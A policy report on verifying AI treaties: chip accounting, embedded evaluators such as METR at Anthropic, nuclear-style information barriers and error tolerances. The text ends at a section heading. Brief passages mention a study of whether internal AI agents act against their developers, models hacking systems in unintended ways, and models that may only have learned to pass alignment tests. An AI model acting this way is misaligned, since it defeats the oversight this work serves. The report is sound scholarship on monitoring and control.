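Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps "several months" of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years after the design was finished, because new chips would have to replace enough of the old ones. These mechanisms might also require cooperation from makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip can use older, simpler manufacturing,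 which rivals could inspect or even carry out together.

The timetable allows for rapid progress in algorithms, for armies and intelligence agencies that use AI for secret work, and for a treaty that must cover even that work. But it assumes that major states make a serious effort. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, most AI computation will remain unverifiable.

The estimate of several months is more plausible for a single device than for a working system. Harack and colleagues say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network scheme at scale are open questions. Both their main designs also need a neutral data centre that rivals build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

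Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months with fairly cheap parts. Five engineers working for four months at $300,000 a year each would cost $500,000. That wouldn't cover the facility that replays the computations or the guards who watch the building.

Baker and colleagues give an order of work but no timetable. Developers would build and pilot the tools, then leading security experts would try to break them. Manufacturers would mass-produce them only after those tests. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology. Precise measurement might require millions of devices, with a sensor or tap for every AI chip. Using one per server rack would be far cheaper but less accurate.

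The largest cost would arise if the chips' own security were found to be inadequate and the chips had to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would cost $480 billion. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of tamper-resistant verification hardware, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

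## Who takes the measurements and what they may see

Verifying an AI agreement requires someone to read the meters, repeat the calculations and report the results. The measurers who can best see a developer's work are mostly those a foreign rival has least reason to trust.

| Measurer | What it can see | Who pays it | Who can remove it | Would a rival state believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | The developer | Nobody outside the company | No, because it is reporting on itself |
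| A hired auditor | What its contract allows | The developer | The developer | Only a little more, since it wants the next contract |
| An embedded evaluator | Internal data and staff, perhaps unreleased models | Donors, in METR's case | The developer, unless a law prevents it | Somewhat, if it publishes criticism, but it relies on the developer's records |
| The developer's own government | What its laws allow | Its taxpayers | Its own leaders | Not much, because it may want its companies to win |
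| A rival government | What its satellites and spies find, plus any agreed inspections | Its taxpayers | The host, which can expel inspectors but not satellites | It would believe itself, but other countries might not |
| An international agency | What the treaty allows | Member states | A host that expels it or leaves the treaty | Probably, if the rival helps to run it |

A developer can publish accurate figures that still mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR, the independent evaluator, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. *Anthropic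 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

Developers also make ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this.

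### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff returned later in the year for a much closer look. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, or about six person-months in total. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

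METR called this access to internal data "unprecedented", but Anthropic could refuse any request. METR relied on documents and conversations with staff. It did not use the unreleased models and never asked to. It therefore depended on Anthropic for the data, though it alone decided how to analyse them.

The main measurement compared how fast scores on Anthropic's capability index grew before and after October 2025. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day each became available to most employees. An outsider who sees only public launches would miss any model that Anthropic used for research but never released.

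METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that software can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on messier work, which is harder to grade, might not have sped up as much.

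METR guessed that AI itself contributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and the effects of the different causes are additive, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so an inspector who only counted operations would have missed it.

### What the redactions leave

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to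 remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can also infer that the redacted evidence probably didn't settle the size of the speed-up, because METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the interval from the benchmark scores alone. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

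There is also some evidence that Anthropic did not control the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic would probably have removed the second finding if it had been able to.

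Readers can't repeat the analysis, so someone who would have interpreted the hidden evidence differently can't show that METR was wrong. This would matter a great deal if the number had legal force. If a rule barred developers from improving their models at more than twice the earlier rate, the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would be consistent with both compliance and a breach.

Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's pilot exercise in early 2026, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from omissions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Evidence of how quickly a company is improving its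 models may be harder to publish because it can also reveal the company's methods.

This problem would be worse for a foreign government. Anthropic withheld the evidence to avoid helping competitors, and a Chinese inspector would represent some of its strongest competitors.

### How independent an evaluator can be

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Donors fund it, and the companies give it free tokens and access to their models. The tokens are worth money, but METR uses them mainly for its work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm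 Accenture as evaluators.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to the people it examines, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

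The criticism of METR's authority is stronger than that of its willingness to disagree, since METR published its unfavourable reviews of Anthropic despite those ties. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to be frank is least reliable when the company has the most to hide. Gyges made these criticisms in September, before METR had finished its assessment, and the redactions support his concern about who controls the evidence.

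An evaluator with deep access is also a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

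METR (2026) also limits how much each employee knows by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. These rules reduce the damage from a leak but make it harder for colleagues to check one another's work.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have little to check if developers made no precise claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can develop standards instead of relying on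 opaque judgement. Her objection is weaker for chips or operations, where an auditor has a number to check.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill this gap. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord sets out four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "robust internal controls" and to an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether those controls work. Each company would also set up a board committee to consider reports from the internal and external auditors.

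The controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment, and the companies would give the responsible staff enough power to do their jobs. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

The accord specifies no penalty and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the government had announced no enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as expecting the companies to be "policing each other". He also considered appointing a board of about ten people to oversee the effort. The accord's text leaves open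 the possibility of making the steps law later.

The companies have since accepted some dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene its board committee. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

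The accord covers only one part of a verification parameter, who measures, and it lets the company choose the auditor. It doesn't specify what quantity the auditor should measure, how much error to allow or how often to report. A company could follow every step without telling a competitor anything about how much computing power it uses or how fast its models are improving.

### Evaluators with legal powers

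Amodei's proposal goes further than the accord. In his September essay, he asked every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment to pace AI, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for others. Altman said he too supported independent evaluators with such access.

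Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, which Anthropic could withdraw during a dispute. By December, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei was asking for legislation on embedded evaluators. Such a law could make their access compulsory.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which these evaluators would be well placed to check. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in about a year as in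 the previous two years, so much of what the evaluators were meant to watch could happen before they arrived.

### Why a rival would still doubt the result

Legal powers would add more to an evaluator's credibility with Americans than with Beijing. The US government is a customer of its AI companies and wants them to stay ahead of China's. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's dates with the companies. Beijing would see a certificate of compliance from that government as much like one from the companies, and Washington would have similar doubts about a certificate from China.

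An international agency that both sides help to run could reduce this problem. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a set size. A technical secretariat governed by both states would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for closer access.

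The agency's inspectors could still work only as long as the host allowed it. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. Hosts also have reason to suspect that what inspectors learn may not stay within a neutral agency. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

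Daley argues mainly that better monitoring can make states less willing to accept any monitoring. A single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who checks its chips, utilisation and network traffic to see whether a training run stayed below the limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading laboratory organises research.

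How serious this is depends on the technology. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to distinguish from anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a silo from the outside, but what goes on inside is more like the fermenter case.

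Better analysis makes even routine records more revealing. A series of reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state must also consider what a rival could extract from stored records with future AI systems, so it may restrict access. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks, and those checks further increase the fear of spying.

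Daley describes how this loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it would be. Missile treaties give some reason for optimism, since new verification methods helped make the 1987 treaty possible, but missiles were easier to separate from the secrets around them. METR's assessment looks more like Daley's loop on a small scale. METR's unusually deep access led to a finding that an outsider couldn't have reached, and Anthropic then withheld most of the best evidence for it. The two sides were also on good terms.

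Daley asks for "filterability", which means separating proof of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. He thinks no one has yet proven that this could work for AI computing against a hostile state.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

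Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. They could check by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

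The United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing such devices for plutonium in 1996. Britain and Norway later designed one together, so that neither country supplied it alone, and rehearsed an inspection in 2009 using a mock warhead that contained radioactive cobalt. For AI, the equivalent device would read a developer's records or meters and report only whether a training run had stayed below the limit. The trusted clusters proposed for repeating declared training would work similarly.

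Both sides must trust the device. The host will suspect that a device built by the inspector records or transmits secrets, and the inspector will suspect that one built by the host is wired to show a green light regardless of what it measures. After the measurement, the host won't let the inspector take the device home because its memory may contain the secret.

Random selection helps an inspector detect rigged devices. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine. If it rigged only one, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will use that device and find nothing wrong with the others. This works only if taking a device apart would expose the tampering, which is a large assumption for a modern chip.

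Some researchers have therefore used very old electronics. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. Nobody in 1975 could have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection, and the chip has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, so experts can examine it. A processor this simple could add up meter readings or compare a total with a limit, but it could not repeat part of a frontier training run.

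In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different approach that avoids collecting the secret. It uses a beam of neutrons and a set of detectors behind the object.

1. The host secretly loads each set of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead should produce.
2. The inspector randomly chooses which set to place behind the object under inspection and which to place behind a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.
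3. The neutrons pass through each object and add its image to the preloaded negative. If the two match, every detector shows the same total and the image disappears.

A host could prepare a special negative to make a fake look genuine, but it wouldn't know which object the inspector would pair with that negative. It would have a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all five. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method in 2016 with arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel-like material, so the measurement itself did not rely on electronics that either side might have altered.

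The experiment shows that two parties can compare physical objects without revealing what is inside them. The method does not transfer directly to AI, because a warhead can be compared with an identical reference warhead, while each frontier training run is new. Daley cites early work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand attack by a state.

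Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if an inspector may keep changing the question. Suppose a run used between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and the inspector may ask whether the total was below any chosen figure. The inspector could halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale with each question, and would know the total to within about 0.7% after ten questions. The parties would need to fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone may ask it. They would also need to account for clues from satellites and spies, which no barrier can filter.

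The secrecy that protects an honest host also makes a red light hard to interpret. The light could mean a forbidden training run, a faulty sensor or a mistake in the declared records, and the inspector can't open the device to find out which.

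## How much error an agreement can tolerate

An inspector's count of chips or operations will rarely match the Prover's declared figure exactly, so an agreement needs a tolerance. Nuclear inspectors start from the smallest breach that matters, then work out how accurate their measurements must be to detect it. If the parties to an AI agreement instead split the difference between their negotiating positions, they won't know how large a breach could go undetected.

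### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA calls this smallest breach a significant quantity. It is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing.

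The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. This assumes the state has already built the necessary factories and tested everything else. The agency's traditional goals for timely detection roughly follow these estimates: one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

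To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use the material balance equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the stock that the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for. It should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, even if nobody has taken anything, because every weighing has an error. Inspectors combine these errors into a standard deviation, σ, and use it to judge whether measurement error alone could explain the MUF.

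Nuclear safeguards can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss of material. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability at a low value such as 1%. When its inspectors check a random sample of items, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much effort the case deserves.

### From a quantity to a tolerance

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and S is the quantity that inspectors must be able to detect. They raise an alarm when the measured gap exceeds z_α × σ. Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that chance exceeds with probability α, the false alarm rate. If S really is missing, the measurements will centre on S. To miss the loss with a probability of no more than β, the inspectors need S to be at least z_β standard deviations above the alarm level. So S must be at least z_α × σ + z_β × σ, which gives

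σ ≤ S / (z_α + z_β)

The tolerance is the alarm level, z_α × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium with 90% probability (z_β = 1.28) and a 1% false alarm rate (z_α = 2.33) requires a σ of at most 2.2 kg. At that limit, the tolerance is 5.2 kg.

A large plant can't meet this condition by weighing alone. If it processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its balance has a standard deviation of 1%, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a 1% false alarm rate, the yearly balance would reveal a loss of 8 kg only 1.3% of the time. The IAEA acknowledges that the detection probability is low in such cases, and it also uses seals, cameras and extra inventories during the year.

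### Missing chips

A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year. About 8,000 hidden chips would reach 10^26 in a year, so S is 8,000. If the Prover owns a million chips, an inventory error of 1% is 10,000 chips, which is more than the number needed for the breach.

For 95% detection and 5% false alarms, z_α and z_β are both 1.645, so σ can be at most 8,000 / 3.29, or about 2,400 chips. The tolerance is then 4,000 chips. If σ were 10,000 chips, inspectors who kept the same false alarm rate would detect the breach only 20% of the time.

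Negotiators would first have to agree on S. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI. Four include outright caps on training, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Cap, in operations | Hidden chips that reach it in a year | Largest acceptable σ | σ as a share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 24,000 | 2.4% |
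| 10^26 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 0.24% |
| 10^25 | 800 | 240 | 0.024% |
| 10^24 | 80 | 24 | 0.0024% |

Public sales estimates are too imprecise to meet even the first row's limit, because Epoch AI's range for one quarter's sales of H100s and H200s implies a σ of about 10%. The last row, which uses the cap in the MIRI draft, allows an error of 24 chips in a million, which only a register of individual chips could achieve. Chips can be counted, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the gap inside a well-run declared building should be zero.

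Errors can still enter through purchases, sales and scrapping. Suppose a Prover starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, buys 300,000 and disposes of 50,000. Inspectors expect 1,250,000 chips but find 1,243,000, so 7,000 are missing. If the standard deviation is 3,000 for purchases, 500 for disposals and 2,000 for the two counts together, and the errors are independent, then

σ = √(3,000² + 500² + 2,000²) ≈ 3,640

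The inspectors raise an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate, which sets the alarm level at about 6,000 chips, but not with a 1% rate, which sets it at about 8,500. The rate chosen during the negotiations therefore decides whether anyone faces an accusation.

A balance reveals chips that leave the declared stock, but not chips that the Prover never declared. The IAEA had this problem in the early 1990s, when it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states. It then expanded its methods to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Undeclared chips may be harder to find than nuclear material because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, they don't give off radiation that a border detector could pick up.

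Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 125 times the 8,000 chips in the example. If the parties tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But any they missed would be missing from every later balance.

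Those chips would also each perform another 1.25 × 10^22 operations every year, whereas a missing kilogram of plutonium remains a kilogram. Over five years, 1,600 hidden chips could perform 10^26 operations, so σ would have to be below about 490. A longer agreement therefore needs a more accurate starting count, although a cheater might not want to wait five years for a model.

### A 6% error in the division of computing power

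The same condition applies to a cap on research. Dean and Larsen project a 6% error for audited disclosures. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough for 7.5 × 10^26 operations a year.

If the 6% is a standard deviation, the smallest excess that auditors could detect with 95% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate, is 3.29 × 6, or about 20 percentage points. A company with a 15% cap could then use about 35% of its computing power for capabilities research before auditors had a 95% chance of detecting the excess. If the 6% is instead a 95% margin of error, the standard deviation is about 3 points and the detectable excess is about 10. To detect an excess of 5 points with the same reliability, auditors would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

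If auditors received a disclosure every two weeks, they would have 26 a year, and averaging them would reduce a random error of 6 points to 6 / √26, or about 1.2. Auditors could then detect an average excess of about 4 points over the year. However, the IAEA distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which stay the same however often inspectors repeat the measurement. A company that files the same borderline project under product development in every report makes the same error 26 times. The 6% figure assumes strong pressure to cheat, so much of the error would probably be systematic.

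### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can examine a random sample of machines instead of all of them. Suppose a Prover has 10,000 racks of 80 chips each. To reach 10^26 operations in a year, it must misuse 8,000 chips, which fill 100 racks, or 1% of the total. If inspectors choose 300 racks at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every misused rack, and so about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

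The IAEA's formula for the sample size is slightly more exact, because inspectors don't check the same item twice:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all.

| Cap, in operations | Racks misused | Sample for 95% detection | Sample for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100 | 296 | 668 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 2,589 | 4,989 |
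| 10^24 | 1 | 9,500 | 9,990 |

Sampling works well when cheating requires misusing many racks, but badly when one rack is enough. It also becomes less efficient as the Prover's stock grows, because the same number of misused racks makes up a smaller share of the stock.

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises misuse. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, a sample of 300 racks has a 78% chance of revealing the breach. The Prover might also move the forbidden work before the inspectors arrive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore recommends inspections at short notice and at random times. At some nuclear plants, operators must submit their records in near real time, before they know whether an inspector is coming. The IAEA also inspects several plants at once so that operators can't hide a shortage at one plant with material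 borrowed from another. Data centre operators could hide missing chips in a similar way.

Shavit's snapshots would let inspectors detect past misuse. If a chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. In 2023 he calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is within a factor of two of the likely stock at the end of 2026.

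Inspectors would need to check an estimated 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. For a run of 10^24, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors.

The calculation assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that every chip takes snapshots. It also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold does not show a violation. The parties would therefore have to set the monitored threshold at half the real limit, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

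### Detecting a breach in time

For a ban on large training runs, the time needed to finish a run matters in the same way as the time needed to make bomb components does in nuclear safeguards. The run takes a year with 8,000 chips and 29 days with 100,000. To stop it, the parties must detect it, analyze the evidence and respond before it finishes. If analysis and response together take 30 days and the cheat starts just after a check, the parties must check at least every 335 days to stop the run on 8,000 chips, and they cannot stop the run on 100,000 chips however often they check.

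| Interval between checks | Longest delay before the parties can act | Chips needed to finish 10^26 operations first |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 44 days | 66,000 |
| 90 days | 120 days | 24,000 |
| 365 days | 395 days | 7,400 |

Frequent checks can be less precise if they are combined with occasional precise ones. With a precise check every 90 days, the fortnightly check only has to find projects with more than 24,000 chips, because these would finish before the precise check could find them. A σ of 7,400 chips is enough for that. Nuclear safeguards similarly distinguish the abrupt removal of a large amount of material from the slow removal of many small amounts.

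But more checks produce more false alarms. With 26 checks a year and a 5% false alarm rate per check, an honest Prover has a 74% chance of setting off at least one. Reducing that yearly chance to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per check, which lowers the acceptable σ for the fortnightly check to 5,400.

Baker and colleagues estimate that for most methods, cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed of detection. They see little point in saving a few hours if the diplomacy that follows will take days. But a month's delay could be serious, because a state could keep a secret copy of a finished model even though it can return diverted plutonium to a guarded store. To catch a training run before it ends, Shavit suggests setting the monitored threshold at a fraction of the limit and inspecting chips continuously.

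### Combining checks

Several weak checks can make a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose chip accounting has a 60% chance of revealing a breach, inspections 50% and whistleblowers 40%. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, so together they have an 88% chance of catching it.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the cheating state has a small, loyal team that can defeat all three checks. If each check still has the same success rate on its own, the combined success rate falls to 76%. Adding more checks that the same team can defeat cannot raise it above 80%.

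Satellites, aircraft and power monitoring all struggle to find small hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and that a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. In a test they cite, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. This is one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

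The 8,000 chips in the example would need roughly 10 megawatts, which is near the limit of what these methods can detect. A cheat could also split the chips between two sites or put them in existing data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, and that many data centres already have that much power.

Checks on different kinds of cheating don't reinforce one another. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a cheat will use a hidden one, and improving the checks on declared data centres would barely raise the overall chance of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the least reliable part of a system as a guide to its overall detection probability.

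### Accusing an honest rival

Even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, most alarms could be false. Suppose a Prover cheats in 2% of years and inspectors check it once a year, detecting 95% of cheating. Over 1,000 years there would be 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of alarms would be real. If the inspectors reduced the false alarm rate to 1% with the same instruments, they would detect only 83% of cheating, but about 63% of alarms would be real.

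A second, independent measurement helps more. If inspectors accuse a party only when both measurements exceed the tolerance, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25% and detection to 90%. About 88% of accusations would then be correct. This is a good reason for a first alarm to trigger only a recount. Similarly, Baker and colleagues say that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by taking a facility's inventory again, despite the time and cost.

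Between rivals, a false alarm can do lasting harm. The accused state must either reveal more than it agreed to or look guilty, and it may suspect that the accuser invented the alarm as an excuse to spy. Inspectors may also start to ignore real alarms if too many are false. Baker and colleagues cite an arms control study that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguities promptly. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't commit a large violation through a series of small, deniable ones.

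Verification can fail because states distrust it, even if nobody cheats and the monitoring raises no alarms. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may decide that a rival is too likely to have subverted the monitoring of its chips. They could then demand full access to each other's workloads. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. That check has very little error, but switching off 100,000 H100s for a week would lose about $34 million in rental income, at $2 per chip per hour.

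### How certain the parties need to be

During the Cold War, American officials disagreed about how good verification had to be. Some wanted near-certainty that the United States would detect any Soviet violation, since even a minor one would show bad faith and might lead to more. Their opponents thought this standard would rule out almost every useful treaty. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the Senate a more modest standard, which was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit. The same disagreement affected the dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

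Each side could cite the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 1983, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The case showed that the Soviet Union would cheat, but also that the United States could detect the cheating years before it mattered, since the radar never entered service.

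For chips, the acceptable error depends much more on the size of the breach than on the required detection probability. With S at 8,000 chips and a 5% false alarm rate, raising the detection probability from 95% to 99.9% lowers the acceptable σ from 2,400 to 1,700. Keeping the detection probability at 95% but lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 operations lowers σ from 2,400 to 24. However, the formula covers only the errors that somebody has thought to include. If there is a 5% chance that a rival knows a way around the whole system, no amount of precision will bring the detection probability above 95%.

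A lower probability may still deter cheating. If the chance of being caught is 20%, cheating is a bad bet when the penalty is more than four times the gain. This is less reassuring to a state that expects the gain to be decisive. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think those capabilities could cause human extinction. No penalty could offset that, so on their view even a small chance of missing a dangerous run is hard to accept.

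Present methods can't detect hidden sites with near-certainty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform between 1.25 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 operations a year. Rivals who insist on detecting every training run of 10^26 operations would therefore have to wait for better methods. They could sign sooner if they judged that one hidden run of that size would leave them time to respond. They are more likely to have that time if each side keeps enough chips and staff to resume its own training.

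## How rivals come to accept a measurement

Two states can agree on a limit and still refuse to accept each other's measurements. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for more than a decade over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in July 1974, but it didn't enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they were keeping to the limit, and they argued about how to measure yields from a distance.

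### Measuring Soviet tests from abroad

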